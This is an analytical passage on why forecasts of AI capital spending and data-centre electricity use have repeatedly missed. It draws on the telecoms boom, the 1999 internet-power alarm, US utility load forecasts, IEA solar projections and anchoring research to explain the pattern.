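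The errors in the January estimates are stronger evidence, because analysts could see the earlier errors when they made later estimates. Spending was about 30% above the January estimate in 2024 and about 44% above it in 2025. For 2026, the August consensus is 47% above the January one. An analyst in January 2026 could have used public information to raise the $540 billion consensus by 37%, the average of the two previous errors. The resulting forecast of $740 billion would have been $54 billion below the August consensus instead of $254 billion below.

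Three years is a small sample, and all three belong to the same boom. For individual companies, there is a longer record. Dow Jones' *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (August 2026) reports a *Barron's* analysis of more than a decade of forecasts for five hyperscalers. Estimates of their capital spending for fiscal 2027 had risen by an average of 183% from their initial level, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. The increases ranged from 78% for Microsoft to 266% for Alphabet, whose estimate went from $82 billion to $301 billion.

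If the 33% is an average of rises and falls, analysts' estimates were also too low before the AI boom, so a single surprise would not easily explain the errors. But all five companies grew into giants during that decade, and most past forecasts will have been too low for companies chosen because they are large today.

### More equipment or higher prices

A capital-spending forecast can rise because companies will buy more equipment or because the same equipment will cost more. It can also change because of when and how companies record their spending. Microsoft's 2026 figures make it possible to roughly separate these causes.

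| Date | Estimate for calendar 2026 | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, before guidance | $154.6 billion (analysts) | | |
| April guidance | $190 billion | +$35 billion | Dearer components and more equipment |
| July guidance | $175 billion | −$15 billion | New treatment of leases |
| October guidance | $170 billion | −$5 billion | Late deliveries |

In April Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion to higher component prices. If analysts' estimates included none of that increase, higher prices account for about 70% of the surprise. If the estimates already allowed for some of the widely known rise in memory prices, prices account for less of the surprise and extra equipment accounts for more. SiliconANGLE put the growth in spending from 2025 to 2026 at 61%, which would be about 40% without the price increases. Microsoft (2026) said in July that it was on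 track to roughly double its physical capacity in two years, which is a similar growth rate of about 41% a year.

The July cut came from an accounting change that extended the assumed life of Microsoft's data centres from 15 to 25 years. Under US rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life generally counts as a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex, much like a purchase. A shorter lease is an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year life, so more of Microsoft's future leases will fall outside capex. Microsoft said that its investment plans for 2026 had not otherwise changed. Under the old treatment, its October guidance would have been about $185 billion.

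Finance leases also make growth in capital spending hard to measure. Microsoft records the full value of each lease when it begins, so one large data-centre lease can sharply raise capital spending for that quarter. The brokerage China Securities puts the growth of four US companies' cash capex in the third quarter of 2026 at 108%, in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). Fitzgerald's figure, which includes finance leases, is 84%.

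Amazon's guidance has a similar problem. Fitzgerald's totals imply that Amazon had spent about $179 billion by the end of September. If its $220 billion guidance used the same measure, Amazon would spend only $41 billion in the fourth quarter, about half as much as in the third. The different measures may explain this, because Amazon's guidance covers cash capex and Fitzgerald adds finance leases. If they don't, Amazon is likely to spend more than its guidance.

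Higher prices affect forecasts for 2027 too. In October 2026 the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast of capex growth at nine American and Chinese companies from 50% to 60%, which would bring their spending to more than $1.5 trillion. The extra ten percentage points amount to about $96 billion, based on 2026 spending of $957 billion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) lists TrendForce's main reasons as higher server prices, component shortages that pushed up quotes, and suppliers who want payment in advance. Prepayments also move spending to a year before the equipment arrives.

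No source separates price from quantity for the whole group. If higher prices accounted for about 13% of spending at every company, as at Microsoft, they would explain about $100 billion of the $794 billion consensus for 2026, and about 40% of its rise since January. Without them the consensus would be about $690 billion. That is lower than the $740 billion the analyst reached by marking up the January estimate, but still far higher than the January estimate of $540 billion. Analysts therefore underestimated both prices and quantities, and the dollar revisions overstate how much more computing equipment the companies are buying.

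The consensus for hyperscalers is also a poor measure of all AI investment, because it leaves out private companies and firms outside the United States and includes spending that is unrelated to AI or takes place abroad. In its August report, Goldman Sachs estimated AI investment in 2026 at about $1 trillion worldwide and $581 billion in the United States, but warned that the estimate may count some leased equipment twice.

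### The telecoms boom and the case against marking forecasts up

An analyst who raises every estimate because the last few were too low will do well until the boom ends, and will then overestimate badly. In the late 1990s, US telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to multiply. Their capital spending peaked in 2000 and had fallen by about half by 2003.

Forecasts came down in steps, much as they had gone up. Nortel, a Canadian maker of network equipment whose sales depended on that spending, expected its revenue to grow by about 30% in 2001. It cut the forecast to 15% that February, and revenue then fell by more than a third. Forecasters who adjust too little will forecast too low in a boom and too high in a bust.

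Goldman Sachs has used earlier booms to argue that AI spending can keep growing. In December 2025 it calculated that hyperscalers would need to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the telecoms cycle, relative to the size of the economy. Analysts' consensus estimate passed that level within months. In August 2026 Goldman compared AI investment with the peaks of several earlier booms, which ranged from 2% to 5% of GDP, and estimated that US AI investment would be 1.8% of GDP in 2026. The two comparisons measure investment differently, so they don't contradict each other. But investment fell after each of those peaks, so reaching that range would be as much a reason to expect a fall as further growth.

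A key question is whether the companies can keep paying. In December 2025 Goldman Sachs thought supply bottlenecks or investors' appetite were more likely to limit spending than the companies' cash. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after capex) of Fitzgerald's four companies has since fallen to $62 billion over twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. The rating agency Moody's expects the usual five companies and the cloud company CoreWeave to spend $800 billion in 2026. That exceeds the $644 billion of cash they generated after dividends in the year to June, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The companies must therefore borrow more, as telecoms carriers did.

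Jefferies reported in November that the cost of insuring against defaults had risen markedly and that lenders were becoming less willing to finance AI projects. Its strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause, but that is a minority view. Microsoft said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and Moody's expects the six companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

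If demand weakened, spending could fall faster than it did in telecoms. Roughly two-thirds of Microsoft's capex in the second quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly chips. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in July that the company could slow these purchases because chips have shorter lead times than buildings. Existing contracts would slow the decline, and the harder they are to cancel, the longer spending would hold up. Moody's counts $2.8 trillion of spending commitments at the five largest companies, including $1 trillion of data-centre leases that have not yet begun. Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments.

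## Projections of data-centre electricity use from 1999 to 2026

Companies report their capital spending every quarter, but there are few official statistics on how much electricity data centres use. Analysts have to model it instead (Masanet and Lei, 2020, *How much energy do data centers really use?*). Even estimates of past use differ between studies, and a projection for 2030 starts from one of those estimates.

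### Three ways to project

The quickest method is extrapolation, which scales up an earlier estimate of total use in line with something that grows alongside the industry, such as internet traffic or investment. The forecaster must also guess how fast efficiency will improve, because the method doesn't model the equipment.

A bottom-up model counts the equipment instead:

electricity per year = number of servers × average power per server × overhead × hours in a year

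Engineers measure the overhead as power usage effectiveness, which is the electricity used by the whole building divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. Cooling accounts for most of the difference between the two. Bottom-up models capture efficiency gains because they use separate power figures for each type of server, but they need a lot of data and appear rarely. Masanet and Lei regard a 2011 study as the most authoritative in the decade before their own. To project future years, a bottom-up model also needs a forecast of equipment sales.

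The third method starts from shipments of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, and multiplies the number shipped by the power each one needs. It leaves out ordinary servers and assumes that every chip will have a building and a power supply ready. Buyers order chips only six months to two years ahead, so figures for later shipments are themselves forecasts.

The calculation below follows 10 million accelerators from shipment to annual electricity use. The formula and most of the inputs come from Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the latest bottom-up study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab). Assume that each server holds four chips, has a maximum ("rated") power of 6 kW, and draws 80% of that when busy and 20% when idle. Its average power is then

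busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 about 20% of AI servers' power goes to training models and the rest to inference, which means running trained models for users. They assume servers are 80% utilised for training and 20% utilised for inference, an average of 32%. In the second column, inference utilisation and idle power are both 30%.

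| Step | Main case | High-inference case |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Average utilisation | 32% | 40% |
| Average power per server | 2.35 kW | 3.0 kW |
| Average power of all servers | 5.9 GW | 7.5 GW |
| Including overhead of 1.14 | 6.7 GW | 8.6 GW |
| Electricity in a year | 59 TWh | 75 TWh |

If every server ran at its rated power all year, the same chips would need about 17 GW and use 150 TWh, two and a half times the main case. Very few measurements show how close servers come to their rated power. The Berkeley Lab researchers assumed 40% utilisation for inference in their previous report, then halved it after industry experts told them that operators must install enough servers for the busiest hours.

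### The alarm of 1999

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* magazine that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and that all computing used 13%. They thought it "reasonable to project" that the digital economy would use half of the grid's power within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the argument that followed.

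Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories draw about 1,000 watts. *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) put a computer and monitor at 150 to 200 watts. Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab recalculated the estimates from measured data. Their estimate of the Internet's electricity use was about one-eighth of the original, and they found that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity needed to manufacture it.

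Mills replied that official statistics counted most of the internet's equipment in the category "other", which covered more than 300 TWh of electricity use in commercial buildings. Koomey pointed out that just under two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers. That left little more than 100 TWh for everything else, including medical equipment and cash machines, but Mills's argument required the category to contain most of roughly 220 TWh of use by internet equipment.

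Most of the error in the ten-year projection came from its starting level. For computing to go from 13% to 50% of US electricity in ten years, while total use grew by 3% a year, its electricity use would have had to grow by about 18% a year. Starting from Koomey's 3%, the same growth would have brought computing's share to less than 12%. The actual growth was also slower. According to slides published by NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, data centres used about 2% of US electricity by 2010, though that figure leaves out computers in homes and offices.

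Koomey found that the errors ranged from fourfold to twenty-fivefold and that all of them overstated electricity use. Honest mistakes would normally have included some underestimates. Mills had written the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the coal industry's Western Fuels Association.

### Internet traffic and the flat decade

Andrae and Edler made a more careful projection in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015). They multiplied data-centre traffic by the electricity used per unit of traffic, with three scenarios for each. In the middle scenario, traffic rises from 1,400 exabytes in 2010 to 107,000 in 2030 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Electricity per exabyte falls by 10% a year until 2021, then by 5% a year. Traffic grows 76-fold and electricity per exabyte falls by 80%, so total use grows about fifteenfold from 196 TWh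 in 2010. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* gives the 2030 total as 2,967 TWh, or 7.5% of world electricity.

Across the three scenarios, data centres would use 3% to 13% of the world's electricity in 2030. In the worst case, all communication technology, including televisions and phones, would use 51%. Andrae and Edler called the worst case for data centres "exorbitant" and thought communication technology as a whole would probably end up between the best and middle cases. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*, Andrae has since lowered these projections, but the old figures still circulate out of context.

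In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues then estimated electricity use by counting equipment. According to Masanet and Lei's summary, data centres worldwide used about 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010. Over the same period, internet traffic grew more than tenfold and storage capacity 25-fold. Andrae and Edler's middle scenario would have reached about 480 TWh by 2018 if traffic had grown at a steady rate.

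The two studies have similar estimates for 2010, 196 and about 193 TWh, but diverge after that. If traffic rose tenfold and total electricity use rose by 6%, electricity per unit of traffic fell by about 25% a year, compared with the 10% a year that Andrae and Edler assumed. The comparison is rough because they counted traffic inside data centres as well as on the internet.

Masanet and Lei give three reasons for the fall. Manufacturers made servers and storage drives more efficient. Operators used virtualisation, software that lets one server run many applications. Most computing moved from small server rooms to large cloud data centres with much better cooling. Some of these gains can happen only once. The ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment can never fall below 1, and Smith and colleagues put the US average at 1.55 in 2018 and 1.45 in 2024.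 Even if cooling and power distribution used no electricity, data centres would now save less than a third of their total use.

Masanet and Lei also warned in 2020 that demand for computing, especially for AI, might begin to outpace efficiency gains during the following decade. Their work therefore doesn't support the conclusion that alarming projections are always wrong.

### The reversal

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2016 report put US data-centre electricity use at about 70 TWh in 2014 and projected about 73 TWh for 2020. By 2023 most estimates were between 150 and 200 TWh. The lab's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* projected that data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity in 2028. In the 2026 update, Smith and colleagues' central projection is 464 TWh in 2028, in the middle of the earlier range, and 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity.

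That apparent stability is the result of large revisions that cancelled out. The market researchers who supply the shipment data cut their forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half but raised their revenue forecasts, because they now expect buyers to choose fewer, more powerful chips. Smith and colleagues also revised the estimate of electricity use in 2024 to 192 TWh, at the bottom of the range in the 2024 report, mainly because of lower shipment data for 2023 and 2024 and new assumptions about inference. The error of a forecast for 2024 therefore depends on which estimate of that year's use one compares the forecast with.

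The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has barely changed its projection of worldwide data-centre electricity use in 2030. In April 2025 it expected 945 TWh, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030*. A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected 950 TWh, compared with 485 TWh used in 2025. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA again expected use to roughly double by 2030, this time to about 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

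Forecasters of US demand have made much larger revisions. In February 2026, EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, published new scenarios in which data centres use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% today (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, *Powering Intelligence 2026*). The research firms S&P Global and BloombergNEF forecast data centres' power demand rather than their share of electricity use.

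| Forecaster | Quantity | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | World use, 2030 | 945 TWh (April 2025) | about 1,000 TWh (November 2026) | +6% |
| EPRI | US use, 2030 | earlier scenarios | 9–17% of US electricity (February 2026) | +60% |
| S&P Global | US power from the grid, 2030 | 117 GW (June 2025) | 183 GW (April 2026) | +56% |
| BloombergNEF | US capacity, 2030 | about 78 GW (December 2025) | 118 GW (July 2026) | +52% |
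| BloombergNEF | US capacity, 2035 | 106 GW (December 2025) | 194 GW (July 2026) | +83% |

S&P Global's figures come from its *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026), and BloombergNEF's latest figures come from its *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026). BloombergNEF had already raised its 2035 forecast by 36% in December 2025, from about 78 GW in April that year, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025).

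Some of the increase was a response to earlier forecasts that had proved too low. Utility Dive reported that US capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% above BloombergNEF's forecast, and S&P Global's figure for 2025 was 11% too low. But raising BloombergNEF's earlier 2030 forecast by 16% would add about 12 GW, and the firm added 40 GW. It attributes most of the change to newly announced projects, whose total capacity grew by 101 GW in seven months. EPRI also counts announced plans, along with operating sites and sites under construction. Forecasts that use this fourth method rise whenever developers announce more projects, even if those developers have never built a data centre, as is the case for 52 of the 100 largest US projects in BloombergNEF's list.

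The IEA's central projection depends more on equipment and on what suppliers can deliver. The agency said in April 2026 that shortages of chips, memory and grid connections had made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, despite booming investment. Data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, as the IEA had projected. But its April 2026 outlook projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year, compared with 50% in 2025. Most of the projection therefore depends on growth halving, and one year of accurate projection is little evidence that it will.

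BloombergNEF's 118 GW also comes from its list of projects, with an allowance for limits on power supply. In July 2026 the firm added an upper-bound scenario based on forecast chip sales. That scenario is 42 GW higher in 2030, at about 160 GW, and the gap widens to 63 GW in 2033. In 2025 analysts, including those at Grid Strategies, had used chip supply to argue that forecasts were too high. According to Utility Dive, the consultancy London Economics International calculated that the data-centre load projected for the United States in 2030 would require 90% of the world's chip supply, which it called "unrealistic". A year later, BloombergNEF's chip-based figure was higher than its project-based one. Comparing forecasts with chip sales is still a useful check, but only if the sales forecast is up to date.

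### Why projections for 2030 still differ

BloombergNEF's analysts told Utility Dive that estimates of US data-centre capacity in 2030 span a range of about 100 GW. Much of that range comes from forecasters counting different things.

Gigawatt figures can mean the power a building can supply to its computers, the largest connection its owner has requested, or the power it draws at its peak. Smith and colleagues convert their 649 TWh into 148 GW of grid connections by assuming that data centres use on average 50% of the connection they request. That assumption is compatible with the 82% load factor of Virginia's data centres, because a data centre's peak draw is usually well below its connection. BloombergNEF's capacity figure is 30 GW lower than the 148 GW, but it expects data centres to take around 12% of US electricity in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data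 center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). Smith and colleagues forecast almost the same share, so the two forecasts are probably similar on energy use.

S&P Global counts cryptocurrency mining, and Smith and colleagues do not. S&P Global's total for 2025 was 64 GW and BloombergNEF's was 47 GW. If the ratio between these totals held until 2030, it would explain about two-thirds of the 65 GW gap between the two firms' forecasts for that year. The rest would come from different expectations about growth.

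Older estimates often cover much more than data centres. *The Cloud Begins With Coal* (Mills, 2013) put the electricity use of the whole digital economy worldwide at about 1,500 TWh, several times any bottom-up estimate for data centres at the time. An IEA estimate cited in Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* puts the use of telecommunications networks alone at 260 to 360 TWh in 2022.

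Forecasts differ even when they cover the same scope. In early 2025 the IEA expected US data centres to use about 430 TWh in 2030, a third less than Smith and colleagues' central projection of 649 TWh, although the two groups used similar methods. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to assumptions about shipments. Their projection is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's latest world total of 1,000 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025, which leaves about 250 TWh for other countries. If both projections are right, use elsewhere would grow by only 40% in five years while US use nearly tripled. Unless companies put nearly all their new AI servers in the United States, either the US projection is too high or the world projection is too low.

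The US figure may be too high because Smith and colleagues' data source assigns every custom AI chip in the world to the United States, although Google, for example, also runs its own chips in the Netherlands and Taiwan. Cutting all accelerator shipments by 15%, partly to allow for this, lowers the 2030 projection from 649 to 578 TWh. Assuming that chips last four years instead of five would, on its own, lower it to 590 TWh. Raising idle power and inference utilisation, as in the second column of the calculation above, gives 782 TWh, the largest effect of any single change they tested. Setting every assumption to its lowest or highest value gives a full range of 521 to 843 TWh.

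Even that range leaves out shortages of grid power, which Smith and colleagues chose not to model. BloombergNEF, which does account for them, estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-centre demand in one year. At that pace, it estimates, developers would have to build 48 GW of gas-fired generation on their own sites by 2035 for its main forecast to come true.

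## Anchoring on past figures and expecting growth to fade

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected capital spending to grow by about 20%. For the decade before 2023, US grid planners expected peak load to grow by about 0.5% a year. Both groups stayed close to past figures, which is usually called anchoring, but sensible forecasting can produce the same pattern.

### Anchoring in experiments and in economic forecasts

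In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman defined anchoring as starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen a 10 and 45% for those who had seen a 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

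Another experiment is closer to forecasting growth. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people multiply the first few numbers and then extrapolate too little. A forecaster who works out two years of rapid growth and guesses the next five could easily make the same mistake.

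Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, looked for anchoring among professionals. They took consensus forecasts of ten monthly US statistics, such as retail sales and consumer confidence, from the early 1990s to 2006. Suppose that forecasters mix their best estimate, E, with an anchor, A, which is the latest published value or the average of the last three:

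F(t) = (1 − w) E(t) + w A(t)

Here w is the weight on the anchor. If w is above zero, the forecast error X(t) − F(t) is partly predictable, and this regression detects it:

X(t) − F(t) = c + γ [F(t) − A(t)] + ε(t), where γ = w/(1 − w)

The regression resembles Coibion and Gorodnichenko's, except that it compares the forecast with past data rather than the previous forecast. For consumer confidence, Campbell and Sharpe estimated γ at 0.71, implying that forecasters put about 40% of the weight on last month's value. If the index was 100 last month and the consensus forecast was 106, the best prediction was about 110.

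They found significant anchoring in eight of the ten series, with a typical weight of about 30% on the anchor. One exception was inflation excluding food and energy, where the consensus was 0.2% in 117 of 176 months, leaving little variation to test. They also checked whether the errors had a more general cause. If anchoring is responsible, the coefficients on the forecast and the anchor should be equal in size and opposite in sign. For consumer confidence they were 0.76 and −0.74.

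Bond traders apparently knew about the bias. US Treasury yields moved sharply in the minutes around each release, but only in response to the part of the error that anchoring did not predict.

### Telling anchoring from caution and from an assumed slowdown

Suppose a company's spending has grown by 20% a year for a decade and its orders now point to 60%. An anchored analyst believes the orders but adjusts too little from 20% and forecasts 40%. A cautious analyst also forecasts 40%, after finding that only half of any unusual rise in past orders turned into spending. A third analyst gets 40% from a model in which growth always moves halfway back to its long-run rate each year. Nobody could tell from the forecast alone which analyst had produced it.

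This kind of caution is correct. Tversky and Kahneman note that predictions should stay closer to the average when the evidence is less reliable, and that people often ignore this rule. In one study, some people rated a student teacher's lesson and others used it to predict how good the teacher would be five years later. The two sets of answers were identical, although one lesson is weak evidence of how well someone will teach in five years.

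More evidence can separate the three analysts.

| Evidence | Anchoring | Reasonable caution | Assumed return to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's errors over many forecasts | Outcomes tend to land further from the starting figure than the forecast | No pattern | A pattern for as long as the assumption is wrong |
| An irrelevant number shown beforehand | Forecast moves towards it | No effect | No effect |
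| Several misses on the same side | Little change | More weight on new evidence | No change until somebody edits the model |

A test for anchoring should use each forecaster's own errors, because averaging can make a group of cautious forecasters look anchored. Campbell and Sharpe used averages, so some of the anchoring they measured may be caution. The quickest way to check a model is to read its documentation, change the suspect assumption and see whether the errors shrink.

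### US utilities after 1973

US electricity load grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In the early 1970s, most utilities forecast demand by extending a trend line through past figures, without allowing for electricity prices or the economy. A trend line fitted to many years of data acts as an anchor, because the old growth rate still affects the forecast long after demand has slowed.

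The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), now a Corporation, collects utilities' forecasts for the whole country. The table shows, for every other year, the growth utilities expected over the following ten years. The figures come from a National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) brief, *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (1994).

| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year |
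|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% |
| 1979 | 4.7% |
| 1981 | 3.4% |
| 1983 | 2.8% |
| 1985 | 2.2% |
| 1987 | 2.1% |
| 1989 | 1.9% |
| 1991 | 2.0% |

Utilities cut their ten-year forecast every year from 1978 to 1985. Nordhaus's regression on all sixteen annual forecasts from 1977 to 1992 gives a slope λ of about 0.8 and almost no drift, so each cut was a good guide to the next. The ten-year window moves forward each year, but consecutive windows share nine years, so most of each change is a true revision. Fourteen pairs of consecutive revisions are enough to rule out a slope of zero, unlike the three pairs available for hyperscalers' 2026 spending.

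This slow adjustment, along with rising construction costs and weak finances, led utilities to cancel more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983. They had already spent almost $10 billion at the 26 sites where spending was highest.

It is less clear whether forecasters should have done better. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts*, a technical study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests that forecasters did not foresee the economic slowdown, and that they either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response. In 1975 it was reasonable to think that growth might recover once the oil shock had passed, but in 1980, after seven years of slower growth, utilities were still forecasting 4.0%. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, compared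 the utilities' projections with those of simple, well-established models. This is a fairer test than hindsight because the models use only data available at the time.

Utilities then made the opposite mistake. *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2004) compared NERC's forecasts since 1983 with later peak demand and found that they had underestimated growth in every period that could be checked. A reader objected in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* that forecasts assume average temperatures and leave out "interruptible" customers, who agree to be cut off in a shortage but usually are not. Hot weather can't explain two decades of misses in one direction, but interruptible customers might explain part of them. NREL also noted in 1994 that utilities were reluctant to raise their projections by more than a small amount, even though demand had been exceeding them.

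### Twelve Western utilities and the 2008 recession

By the 2000s utilities were again forecasting too much growth. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), a Berkeley Lab report, compares the plans that twelve large western US utilities filed between 2003 and 2007 with demand up to 2014. Eleven of the twelve overestimated growth in energy use, and of the eleven utilities that forecast peak load, eight overestimated that too. On average, the utilities expected energy use to grow by 1.6% a year, but it did not grow. The journal version, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning* (2018), cites overestimated economic growth as a key reason.

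Carvallo and colleagues also followed the same utilities' later forecasts, made during and after the recession. The table gives annual growth in energy use up to 2014 for two of them.

| Utility | Start of forecast | Forecast growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avista | 2006 | 2.35% | −0.07% |
| Avista | 2007 | 2.60% | −0.38% |
| Avista | 2009 | 1.78% | −0.41% |
| Avista | 2011 | 1.62% | −1.11% |
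| Portland General Electric | 2007 | 1.78% | 0.23% |
| Portland General Electric | 2009 | 2.10% | 0.09% |
| Portland General Electric | 2012 | 2.30% | −0.18% |

Avista lowered its forecasts slowly, and Carvallo and colleagues found that the forecasts closely followed the growth rate of two years earlier. That looks like anchoring on recent growth, although delays in getting data would have the same effect. Portland General Electric raised its growth forecast while demand stagnated, which a forecaster anchored on recent figures would not do. Idaho Power, Puget Sound Energy and Seattle City Light also forecast faster growth from 2012 onward than they had forecast from 2006 onward.

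An expected rebound explains these increases better. Most of the utilities wrote that they expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had after earlier recessions. Avista predicted in its 2009 plan that the recession would end by 2011, and it kept that date in its 2011 plan. About three-quarters of the twelve took their economic and population forecasts from outside sources such as consulting firms, so part of the error came from economists. All twelve also went through the same recession, so the eleven overestimates are much weaker evidence than eleven independent mistakes would be.

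The utilities' ranges were too narrow as well. Nine of them published low and high cases for energy use, and actual growth was below the low case at seven. Tversky and Kahneman reported the same fault in experiments, where ranges that people thought had a 98% chance of containing the answer missed it about 30% of the time. They attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from their best estimate and don't move far enough from it in either direction.

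### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The IEA publishes scenarios for the world's energy system in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. Unearthed, Greenpeace's news site, strongly criticized them in *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). The Outlooks of 2002 to 2010 showed the world adding between 1 and 5 GW of solar capacity in 2015, but it added about 50 GW. Annual additions rose from under 20 GW in 2010 to 97 GW in 2017, according to the IEA's own *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Even so, the main scenario in the 2018 Outlook had additions declining to 90 GW a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

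The researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted each year's IEA solar projection on one chart. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, noticed that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations, then drew a nearly flat line from there. This suggests that the low projections came from an assumption in the method, because forecasters who were reluctant to abandon their previous forecast would have set the starting point too low as well.

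Koomey suggests two possible explanations for the IEA's solar forecasts. The IEA's main scenario holds government policy roughly constant, and the agency seems to treat policy as nearly the only driver of solar installations. Its model may also cap the share of wind and solar power. Koomey and colleagues had earlier found similar caps in the US government's energy model, where the caps limited wind power even in scenarios with high carbon taxes.

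The projections were hard to reconcile with falling costs. According to Koomey, solar panel costs fall 20–25% each time cumulative production doubles. About 400 GW existed at the end of 2017. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would multiply that by six, or about 2.6 doublings, and so cut costs by roughly half. It is odd to expect buyers to keep installing the same amount each year at half the price.

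The IEA responds that its scenarios are not predictions, according to Unearthed. Carbon Brief's *‘Profound shifts’ underway in energy system, says IEA World Energy Outlook* also notes that the agency does not consider the Outlook a forecast. This defence is partly right, because a scenario that holds policy constant hasn't failed if governments adopt new policies. But Koomey argues that if policy had caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should have allowed growth to continue.

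The defence also doesn't cover the IEA's separate five-year reports on renewable energy, which are forecasts. Evans (2016), in *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, found that earlier editions had consistently been too low. The 2016 edition raised the forecast but still showed growth slowing. Carbon Brief's *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (2022) implies that the agency raised its forecast of growth by about 38% in 2021 and another 28% in 2022. The IEA attributed the 2022 increase to the energy crisis and the policies that followed it. No forecaster could have known much of that in 2020, but it is a weaker explanation for the larger increase in 2021.

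pv magazine reported that a study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 found the IEA's projections of total energy demand largely accurate but its solar projections much too low. This doesn't settle whether staff were anchoring, because total energy demand changes slowly, so forecasts that stay close to past figures would be fairly accurate anyway. The agency has since changed its view of solar, and its 2024 Outlook has solar generation quadrupling by 2030, according to *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024).

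### Which way anchoring pushes a forecast

Anchoring on a past growth rate makes forecasts too low when growth speeds up and too high when it slows. If demand has been growing by 2% a year and growth rises to 6%, a forecaster who weights the old and new rates equally will forecast 4%. If growth instead falls to zero, the same forecaster will forecast 1%. Anchoring on a past level, by contrast, makes forecasts too low whenever the quantity is rising, even at a steady pace. Correcting a forecast for anchoring therefore requires knowing what the anchor is and whether growth is speeding up or slowing.

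Analysts' forecasts of capital spending are consistent with anchoring on the previous year's level. Their January estimates for 2024, 2025 and 2026 predicted only 36%, 27% and 34% of the increase that followed, using the August consensus for the 2026 outcome. In Campbell and Sharpe's formula, that puts about two-thirds of the weight on the previous year's spending, twice the typical weight in forecasts of monthly statistics. The estimates are also consistent with analysts assuming that growth would soon return to about 20%. Caution alone is a poor explanation, because analysts forecast 20% growth again for 2025 just after spending had grown by 56%. They were learning slowly, and by January 2026 they expected 31% growth.

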